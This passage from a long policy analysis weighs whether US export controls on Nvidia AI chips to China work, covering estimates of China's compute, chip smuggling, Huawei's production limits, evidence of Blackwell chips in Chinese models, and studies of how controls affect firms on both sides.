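But Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to get this result. The system fills 16 racks where Nvidia's fills one, and it needs 6,912 optical modules to carry data among the chips, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. Every module uses power and can fail. Any chip in the CloudMatrix 384 can exchange data with any other at full speed, but in Huawei's planned system of 8,192 chips, messages between distant chips must share connections and may have to wait.

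Electricity is the smaller part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the arithmetic speed of about 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. That is 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100 equivalent. A real H100 in a standard Nvidia server needs about 1.3 kilowatts. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 0.8 kilowatts would cost less than $600 a year, which is trivial next to $79,000, so Huang was right that a country with plenty of energy can afford inefficient chips.

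Software is a bigger obstacle, especially for training. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Other Chinese companies have since reported more success. The developer Zhipu has disclosed training on Ascend chips, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats Meituan's claim as plausible enough to examine but not as settled.

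Clustering also can't increase the number of chips a country has. If a Chinese developer needs five Ascends for work an American developer can do with one B300, nobody else can use those five. In 2026, Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, and its chips will provide less than 4% as much total compute.

### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed. The unit leaves out memory, so it undervalues chips meant for inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025, and they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

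Before Nvidia had delivered any H200s, Aqib Zakaria estimated in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He had 90% confidence that the true number was between 1.8 and 4.8 million. About 460,000 came from legal purchases of foreign chips and about 450,000 from smuggling. The remaining 1.9 million or so came from chips made by Chinese companies and chips they rented abroad.

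His colleague Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but started from how much computing China's AI work requires. His estimate begins with the roughly 560,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies need for training and inference, then assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment. The agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates is limited support for the figure because the second depends heavily on that assumption. If the share were 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

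In October 2026 the Institute for Progress gave a higher figure of 4.6 million, including about 1 million rented abroad. It expects 8.8 million in 2027. A Chinese government research centre reported 2,592 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) of AI compute at the end of September, up 146% in a year, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. The report doesn't specify how many bits long the numbers in these operations are. If they are 16-bit, the total would equal about 2.6 million H100s, and if they are 8-bit, about half that.

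| Estimate | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, counting chips | Chips in China and rented abroad | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) |
| ChinaTalk, counting work | The same | 2.8 million (1.9–5.6 million, if 10–30% of chips are working) |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | The same | 4.6 million |
| Chinese research centre, September 2026 | AI compute in China | 1.3 or 2.6 million |

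Smuggling is the hardest part to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz et al., 2026) estimates that smugglers had diverted 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle value would be about a third of all the compute China had at the time. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, and adjusts for the share of smuggling that comes to light, a guess with a middle value of 25%. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by how much each one sells. Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which the researchers based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

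Trade records offer some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could customs classification errors.

The United States has far more AI compute than China. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which reports Epoch AI's data.

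If 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, the total was about 22 million. It was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, so it may have reached 35 million by mid-2026. The shares above would put roughly 25 million of these in the United States and 3.5 million in China. The figure for China is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate after subtracting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, though both probably depend on some of the same shipment data.

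So the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, counting by where the compute is located. Patel's ratio of ten to one was close, but Huang was far off when he said the United States has 100 times as much as anywhere else. His figure also worked against his argument, since a country with a hundredth of America's compute would hardly have plenty. The ratio of 16 to one covers only training, and may mean that Chinese companies use a smaller share of their compute to train the best models.

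### What one quarter of sales adds

To turn Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in one quarter into compute, suppose that:

- all the money was for H200s, with nothing for networking or other equipment;
- each cost $25,000, which is what H100s cost in two smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists (5,600 chips for $140 million and 10,000 for $250 million);
- every chip reached a Chinese data centre and went to work;
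- China had 4.6 million H100-equivalents already; and
- it would not have obtained any of this compute in another way.

The sales then amount to 96,000 chips. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips would add about 2.1% to China's compute. Using ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for China's existing compute instead gives 3.4%.

The price is the least certain number in this estimate, because H200s have more memory than H100s and Nvidia's Chinese customers may have paid more. If each chip sold for $37,500, as in another of Epoch AI's cases, the sales would come to 64,000 chips, or 1.4%.

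Some of the chips may also have been H20s. China spent almost $18 billion on its 1.5 million H20s, or about $12,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 200,000 H20s, which would add only 0.65% in H100-equivalents. Yet they would have about 1.7 times the total memory bandwidth of the 96,000 H200s, so a Chinese company that wanted to serve a finished model might prefer them even though they would add far fewer H100-equivalents.

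The rule that a doubling is worth just over three months gives some idea of what sales of different sizes would mean for China's best models:

| H200s added | Share of China's compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 96,000 (one quarter's sales) | 2% | about 3 days |
| 600,000 | 13% | about 2½ weeks |
| 3 million | 65% | about 10 weeks |

The middle row shows the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Chinese regulators have held back large-scale imports. The Indian Express repeats this figure from Reuters, but it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since that many chips would cost $15 billion at the assumed price. The last row is a scenario from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

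The three-day estimate assumes that the new chips go to Chinese developers in the same proportions as the old ones. One estimate, discussed below, is that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, one of China's best models, on about 4,500 Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip has roughly 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 or H200, so 96,000 H200s would have the computing power of about eight such clusters. If they all went to one strong developer, its next model could arrive much more than three days earlier.

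### Signs that compute is scarce

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. Patel cited such statements from DeepSeek's founder and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huang didn't dispute them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule on renting chips abroad "sets everyone back in China." Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a disappointing model or to win government support. But they also have a reason to play it down, because the Chinese government wants to show that it can do without American technology.

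Their spending is better evidence. Grey-market prices for smuggled chips can be 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. In one case, a broker bought about 2,000 chips for $50 million and sold them for $103 million. Buyers who had all the compute they needed would be unlikely to pay double for chips without a normal warranty. This seriously weakens Huang's claim but doesn't completely refute it, because a company can be short of compute for its customers and still have enough to train a dangerous model.

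The H200s in Hong Kong are evidence of the opposite, at least for the government. Officials in Beijing apparently valued protecting domestic chipmakers more than getting the compute immediately, but the companies they were deciding for wanted the chips.

Chinese models are close behind American ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best models of any kind by about four months. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks, and the Institute for Progress puts China's overall lag at about six and a half months. The size of the gap depends on the test. In March 2026, the leading Chinese model trailed the leading American one by only 2.7% in a ranking based on which answers people preferred. But American and British government testers found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well below the newest American models at cyber tasks, according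 to Heffernan.

### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

In November 2026, UnemploymentLabs, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported that six recent Chinese models contain traces of Nvidia's barred Blackwell chips. The models come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

The method relies on how training begins, when software fills the model's parameters with random-looking numbers. A common program generates these numbers from a single starting number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The chip divides this work among its processor blocks, so each number's position depends on how many blocks the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

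Training then changes almost all of these numbers but leaves a few nearly as they were, such as any parameters for a rare symbol that never appeared in the training data. DePue's group looked for combinations of seed and block count that would reproduce those values. It tried about 6 trillion combinations, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the group selected 469 rows of numbers and reproduced 445 of them exactly on a real B300. Another 16 were very similar, and training had partly altered the last 8. An H100 couldn't reproduce the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and a B300 failed. iXBT reports in *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) that the group also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and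 it identified the hardware correctly every time.

The traces show which kind of chip generated the starting numbers. A developer could generate them on a Blackwell chip and train the model on another kind, though it would have little reason to. The group found one alternative explanation, an AMD chip with an unusual configuration, which it ruled out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers very unlikely for the other five models.

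The traces also can't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developers got access to them. The researchers write that their findings don't establish "whether export controls were violated", according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of obtaining Blackwell servers and of using more of them in Thailand. An unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The location matters because renting chips in Thailand could have been legal at the time, whereas chips in Inner Mongolia would almost certainly have been smuggled.

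The results have had little outside confirmation so far. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked them, but he hasn't named the researchers. The group published its code, but by mid-November the public files didn't cover all six models, and nobody outside the group had repeated the full tests on physical chips.

The group also estimated that the five largest runs took about 12,000 Blackwell chips, assuming that each developer used the same type of chip throughout training. The researchers say they aren't confident in this number. If it is even roughly right, it supports Huang's case, because 12,000 Blackwells equal about 30,000 H100s, less than 1% of China's compute. The newest models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun show signs of having been trained on Hopper chips instead, so a Chinese company can evidently build a competitive model without Blackwell.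 But the estimate covers only final training runs, and Patel would expect a shortage to affect the experiments before them and the inference afterward.

### Why a short lag doesn't show that controls fail

Whether the chip controls are working depends on how far behind China would be without them. China has excellent researchers and large companies, and with free access to chips it might have drawn level or taken the lead. The controls could therefore be working even if China is only a few months behind, though critics often argue that such a small gap means they are failing.

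The controls also took effect slowly. Chinese companies legally bought about 116,000 H800s, which calculate as fast as the H100, before Washington restricted their sale in October 2023. DeepSeek was able to buy the American chips it used to train its well-known early models because the restrictions came late, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Chips bought in 2023 still work in 2026, so a restriction on new sales hurts the buyer gradually, as its old chips fall behind newer ones.

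Smuggling and renting chips have also shortened the lag. Supporters of denial can reasonably say that these leaks are a reason to tighten the rules. But a policy that leaks hundreds of thousands of chips is failing in practice, whatever it might achieve with better enforcement, so supporters can't credit the current rules with what those rules would have done without the leaks.

Finally, the lag compares the best models on each side, so it is a poor measure of how many people or programs can use them. If two countries have equally good models but one can run seven times as many copies, that country is stronger in AI.

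A short lag is still evidence against the promise that the controls would produce a lead of several years. If Chinese models were still only four months behind in 2028, after two years of strict enforcement and with little access to American models' answers, it would be hard to believe that Nvidia's chips had mattered very much.

### Better algorithms and learning from rivals

Huang thinks that algorithms matter more than hardware. He told Patel that transistors improve by about 25% a year, while good computer science can make a calculation ten times more efficient. He said a shortage of chips has pushed Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. One example of such a method is mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of a model for each token and so needs much less compute.

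A better algorithm multiplies the effect of whatever compute a developer has. Suppose China has a sixteenth of America's training compute and finds a method that is ten times as efficient. Its effective compute rises to ten sixteenths of America's, but falls back to a sixteenth if American developers adopt the method too. Chinese companies publish many of their methods and their models' weights, so their rivals can copy them quickly, while leading American companies keep much more secret. Developers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to new methods.

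Better algorithms do help China reach any dangerous capability that has a fixed threshold. If a certain kind of cyberattack requires a model of a certain quality, each algorithmic improvement reduces the compute that model requires, and the chips China already owns may become sufficient, even if American developers have the same method and are further ahead. Over time, Huang's threshold claim becomes more likely to hold for any particular capability, including those the controls were meant to keep from China.

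Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the compute that the stronger model's developer used to find out what a good answer looks like. The Institute for Progress believes distillation explains why China is about 6.5 months behind instead of 13, which would make it worth as much as a fourfold increase in training compute. The estimate deserves some caution because it is inferred from an index of models' abilities and the institute favours tighter controls. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about Chinese companies distilling their models. China has rejected the American accusations.

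A developer that depends on distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it will struggle to take the lead. American companies can also slow it down by closing suspicious accounts or by keeping a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Distillation does much less to replace the chips needed for inference. It can produce a smaller model that costs less to run, but a company that wants to run a million copies still needs enough compute for all of them.

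## Whether China can replace the chips it is denied

A refusal to sell costs a buyer less if it can get something as good elsewhere. Trade officials call this foreign availability, and American regulations define it in some detail. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, officials have to find four things before they can say that a good is available to a country like China:

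- The good is available in fact, meaning that the country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- The quality is comparable. Officials look at function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and anything else that bears on the reason for the control.
- The quantity is sufficient to make the American control ineffective. For China, this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military potential.

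The president can keep a control even when a good meets all four conditions, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the supply. That made sense when the supplier was likely to be an ally, but if China makes the chips itself, the president would have to negotiate with Beijing. Congress largely replaced the law behind the test in 2018, so the test is more useful here as a definition than as a procedure.

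### Availability, quality and quantity

Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX all sell Chinese accelerators. It is less clear whether China really makes them, since many of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs contain silicon from TSMC and much of the memory is probably foreign, as discussed below.

Whether Chinese chips are comparable in quality to imported ones depends on the job. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still use Nvidia's chips for training and use Chinese chips mainly for inference, according to the Russian edition of Inc. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, concedes that Chinese accelerators perform worse than imported ones, but says in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* that their attraction is guaranteed supply.

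Nvidia's chips are also priced well above Huawei's in China. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is about $112,000 per chip, while Huawei was asking about $37,000 for an Ascend 950DT in September. The H200 has twice the TPP at three times the price. Some of the difference pays for the rest of the server, but buyers would hardly pay this much if they thought the Ascend was as good.

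Whether China can make enough chips depends on whose needs count. UnemploymentLabs estimated that the five largest training runs it examined used the equivalent of about 30,000 H100s. If China's armed forces wanted that much compute, Huawei could probably supply it, so China may already pass the test as worded in the regulation. But the US government also wants to limit what commercial developers can build, and their demand is much larger. Xu admits that Huawei can't make enough chips even for its Chinese customers.

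Someone who says China can already replace Nvidia and someone who says it can't may therefore both be right, if the first is thinking of a military programme and the second of ByteDance.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 that year. Bloomberg also reported that the whole Ascend line might use up to 1.6 million dies (the separate pieces of silicon) in 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 910Cs, though the figure is sometimes quoted as 1.6 million chips.

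If all of them were 910Cs, they would equal about 630,000 H100s, or 14% of the Institute for Progress's estimate of the compute China has. The institute expects China to add 4.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless Huawei and its Chinese competitors expand very quickly or most of the added compute comes from foreign chips.

DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, a fifth of 800,000. Chinese technology companies had also ordered more than 2 million H200s by December 2025, according to Reuters' sources cited in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Companies may order more than they need when they expect rationing, but the gap is large even if half of those orders were excess.

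### Lithography and yield

A chip factory prints circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by shining light through a pattern. The best factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw very fine lines in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China. The Dutch government has since restricted exports of some of ASML's older machines as well.

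SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, therefore uses light with a wavelength about 14 times as long. To draw fine lines with it, SMIC splits one layer into several patterns and prints them in turn. Each extra exposure takes machine time, and a slight misalignment can spoil the chip. SMIC can make chips of roughly the 7-nanometre class this way, but TSMC has made them in volume since 2018.

Yield is the share of dies that work. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the figure for Huawei's AI chips had reached nearly 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. A common rule for randomly scattered defects is:

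yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area of the die)

Huawei's use of smaller dies for the 950 series looks sensible. If a die has a 40% yield, shrinking its area by 40% raises the yield to about 58% (0.4^0.6). The factory can also fit 1.67 times as many dies on each wafer, so it gets about 2.4 times as many good ones.

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Making them cheaply may take years longer.

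### High-bandwidth memory

Memory may now limit China more than processors do. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips, joined by thousands of vertical connections, that sits beside the processor. One bad layer can ruin a stack, so if each of 12 layers has a 97% chance of being good, only about 69% of stacks will work.

No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Washington bars the three main foreign makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, from selling it to China. CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of working memory, has reportedly begun trial production of an advanced type called HBM3E, but the prospectus for its share sale lists no HBM project. Huawei says it uses its own HBM designs in the 950 series but doesn't say who manufactures the memory.

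A source told Reuters that Chinese companies also get foreign HBM on the grey market. The September report, relayed by CNews, said the memory shortage had raised the prices of Chinese AI chips by 20% to 50% within two months. The price of the 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Inc. reports a larger rise, 60%, for the 950DT.

A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but Huawei can't serve them without enough memory and good dies. In the short run, the extra demand therefore mostly raises prices. The ban still helps Huawei over several years, because the higher profits can pay for new factories.

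### Replacing chips now or becoming able to sooner

Critics of the controls often claim both that China can already replace the chips and that denying it the chips helps it replace them sooner. If the first claim were fully true, the second would matter much less, since China would have little left to achieve. The shortages suggest that the first claim is not fully true. The second is harder to establish because it depends on what China would have done without the controls.

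China was trying to make its own chips long before the export controls of October 2022. In 2014 the government set up the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan to invest in the industry. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, came with a target that by 2025 the country would produce 70% of the chips it used. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, and in July 2022 analysts at TechInsights found a 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine.

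The Big Fund's second round, in 2019, was 47% larger than the first. Its third, in 2024, was 69% larger than the second, at 344 billion yuan. This modest acceleration suggests that China was already trying to develop its own chips before it lost access to Nvidia in 2022. But American pressure also began before 2022. Washington put Huawei on the Entity List of foreign organisations that need licences to receive American technology in May 2019, and added SMIC in December 2020.

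The controls probably changed how Chinese customers behave more than how the government does. Subsidies can pay for a factory, but they can't easily get an internet company to buy a worse chip. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the controls made the push for self-sufficiency more unified and urgent. That seems right, but the evidence that this push produced chips earlier is weaker, because American controls on tools and memory hold back the same factories that the chip ban gives China a reason to expand.

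The growth of Chinese chip companies is weak evidence that China can replace the chips it is denied. CXMT's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was more than eight times what it had been a year earlier, but it came from ordinary memory during a worldwide shortage, so we can infer little from it about the accelerator controls. Analysts suggest that Chinese chips will supply 90% of China's AI accelerator market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But a high share is easy to reach when both governments are keeping the main competitor out, and China could still be seriously short of chips.

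Even if denying China chips speeds up its own chipmaking, the controls may be worthwhile for someone who expects a short contest. Suppose the controls leave China short of chips until 2030, but without them it would have depended on Nvidia until 2032. Someone who expects AI to be decisive in 2028 would accept that trade, but someone thinking about 2035 would not, because the controls would have brought forward an independent competitor without any lasting benefit.

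### Why Beijing held back American chips

China has repeatedly turned down chips that the United States was willing to sell. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again in July 2025, Chinese officials told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, citing security concerns. Nvidia stopped making the H20 and about 700,000 chips sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

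Officials then took a similar approach to the H200. Geo News' *China limits access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump's ban withdrawal* (2025) reported that companies wanting the chip would have to explain why Chinese suppliers couldn't meet their needs. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) described another proposal, which would have required each purchase to include a set ratio of domestic chips. By July 2026, officials were reportedly allowing limited purchases for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, while pressing companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

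The figure of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong comes from two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by CNA. Nvidia's licensed sales to China would account for far fewer. At the roughly $27,000 per chip Nvidia was asking in December 2025, the October quarter's $2.4 billion would have bought about 89,000 H200s. In the July quarter, H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which Fortune put at $89 billion. At the same price, that is fewer than 33,000 chips, so the two quarters total at most about 122,000.

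That total fits what Beijing has reportedly let in. CNA reports that several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had approved ten buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If all ten received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000.

Most of the chips in Hong Kong could then be ones that Nvidia had not yet counted as sales to China. Nvidia might still have owned them, or server makers elsewhere might have bought them, which would put the revenue under another country. The number is physically possible, since Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in December 2025, including 100,000 combined with another processor. It is also below the nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had licensed by May.

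American rules limited shipments to China to half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. To send China 600,000 H200s under this limit, Nvidia would have had to ship 1.2 million to American customers, when most of them wanted newer chips. That is reason to doubt either the 600,000 figure or the assumption that all the chips were licensed.

Price helps explain why Beijing would refuse chips that Chinese companies wanted. An H200 at $27,000 would be cheaper than Huawei's 950DT, even after a 25% American duty, and would have twice the TPP. If Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they liked, Huawei would lose customers for its best chip just as it was trying to expand.

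China's refusal of H200s is a problem for supporters of denial because, as Graylin and Rosenwasser noted, a government racing towards human-level AI would be unlikely to turn them down. Beijing may think, however, that smuggled and rented chips are enough for its best developers. The refusals also mean that American controls were not always what kept Nvidia's chips out of China. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that China had largely refused H200 deliveries even before Nvidia halted them.

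China's ability to replace some American chips causes at least as much trouble for managed sale as for restriction. Washington allowed H200 sales partly in the hope of slowing China's push for self-sufficiency, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing can defeat that plan by admitting American chips only where Chinese ones fall short. If it lets in H200s for training and reserves inference for Huawei, China gets the compute it needs most and Huawei keeps the customers it can serve best. American sales would then help Chinese developers without doing much to weaken Chinese chipmakers.

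Supporters of managed sale can reply that Beijing is pushing domestic chips because the United States restricted its access to American ones. The United States cut off the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, and a supplier that does this is hard to rely on. ServerNews also describes Beijing's push as a response to the H20 ban. This explanation is plausible, but a friendlier policy now would not necessarily end the push, because Chinese officials would still know that Washington could change its mind again.

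Beijing has not shut out Nvidia altogether. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million units of the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card, for over $35 billion. The orders may not all be filled, but the companies would have little reason to order so many if they had enough Chinese chips.

### Effects on American suppliers

The cost to American companies has had the most careful study. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, examined 156 suppliers whose Chinese customers Washington had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. It covered 250 such events between 2010 and 2022 and compared each supplier's share price with what the wider market would have predicted.

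Within 20 days, the shares had fallen by 2.5% more than expected, or about $857 million for the average supplier. Across all 156 suppliers, that comes to roughly the paper's total of $130 billion. Company accounts show that the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to similar exporters to China. The suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries over the next three years.

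The listed Chinese companies did better at finding replacements. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly. Non-American companies that already sold to them also earned more revenue. The paper gives the example of ASML, which sold Chinese companies more chipmaking machines until the Dutch government stepped in.

These results may not carry over to Nvidia. The share-price data end just as the accelerator controls begin, and most of the suppliers sold electronics or industrial machinery for which demand was limited. Nvidia has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill, so it can sell them to other buyers. Investors' reaction in the first 20 days may also have been too strong or too weak.

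The argument that controls weaken American innovation also assumes that lower sales lead to less research. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at 30 companies in a semiconductor share index and compared those affected by the controls with those that weren't, using their accounts and what their managers told investors. It found no harm to innovation, according to a summary in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), but with only 30 companies it could easily have missed a small effect.

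CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepts that controls reduce American companies' profits, but argues that the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more than lost sales. This is a fair point about the policy's aim, but it also makes the growth of non-American suppliers more worrying. A control that mainly moves sales from an American company to a Dutch or Chinese one weakens the American company's relative position as well as reducing its profits.

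### Effects on Chinese innovation

Studies disagree about whether export controls make Chinese companies more inventive. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule on goods that might help China's armed forces. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18, so the researchers could compare companies that had imported the controlled products with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

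Two other studies cover the Entity List. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) measured the financial damage to companies on the list, and *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, counted their patents. Both compared these companies, before and after Washington added them, with similar companies not on the list.

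| Study | Companies and years | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese importers, 2000–2013 | Research spending up 49%, patent applications up 41%, sales down 3% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Public and private Chinese companies, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33%, assets down 36% |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 listed companies in a sample of about 28,000, 2006–2021 | Fewer patents, of lower quality |

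Liu and colleagues offer the best evidence that controls can backfire. Imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55%, so companies had not simply switched to suppliers in other countries. Chinese makers of these goods filed over four times as many related patent applications, though from a tiny base, with an increase of about 0.07 applications per company a year. Their research spending rose too, but in a stricter comparison of closely matched companies, only the rise in patent applications remained statistically significant.

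The comparison may also overstate the effect. One criterion for dropping a product was whether China could get it elsewhere. Companies that had imported the dropped products might therefore have had less need to innovate even if Washington had controlled those products too.

Cao and colleagues found that the fall in patents came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors, which may explain much of the disagreement. The 2007 rule cut off goods, which a company can try to copy or do without, while an Entity Listing can also cut off people who know how to do the work. A ban on Nvidia's chips is more like the 2007 rule, but Huawei and SMIC have had to cope with losing both. The question is still open because Albertson and colleagues cite several other studies in which listed companies did more research and filed more patents.

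The 58% loss of revenue suggests that listing does serious damage, though not enough to close the average company. But Albertson and colleagues can't tell whether a listed company moved its business to a new firm under another name. If some did, part of the apparent loss is revenue that moved to the new firms.

None of these studies measures whether Chinese factories can make good accelerators in large numbers, which is what the chip dispute is about, and patents are a poor guide to it. The studies also compare some Chinese companies with others, so they miss anything that affected both groups, such as a national campaign to replace American technology.

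### American satellites after 1999

Opponents of chip controls often cite commercial satellites as a case where controls damaged the country that imposed them. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed soon after launch. Congress later concluded that American companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating such failures. From March 1999 it required the State Department to license satellite exports as weapons. The rules also covered satellite parts and sales to allies.

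The American share of the market then fell. Ryan Zelnio put it at an average of 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards in a 2006 article in The Space Review. Revenue figures from the Satellite Industry Association show a smaller drop, from roughly 60% to roughly 40%.

The controls certainly caused some of this. A European buyer of an American satellite might wait months for permission to discuss a technical problem with its own supplier. The French manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space saw an opportunity and advertised satellites without American parts, which China could launch. (Some parts turned out to have come from an American company after all.)

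But other changes happened around the same time as the law. Telephone and internet companies had ordered many satellites in the late 1990s, including large American-built networks such as Iridium, and orders collapsed in the early 2000s. European manufacturers were also merging and improving. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of all these changes to the controls. Without a good estimate of how the American share would otherwise have changed, one can say at most that the controls made the fall worse.

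The policy also partly worked. Nearly all Western satellites contained American parts, so few flew on Chinese rockets after 1999. In 2014 Washington moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on exports to China. Officials evidently thought the expensive mistake had been applying the same restrictions to allies as to China.

Satellite customers who wanted to avoid American licences could buy from an experienced European manufacturer. A Malaysian data centre that wants to avoid American chip rules has no comparable choice, because Huawei can't yet meet demand in China. If Huawei ever has chips to spare, restrictions on third countries, such as the November remote-access rule, will carry a risk more like the one American satellite makers faced, of losing customers to a foreign supplier.

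## Whether sales keep China dependent on American technology

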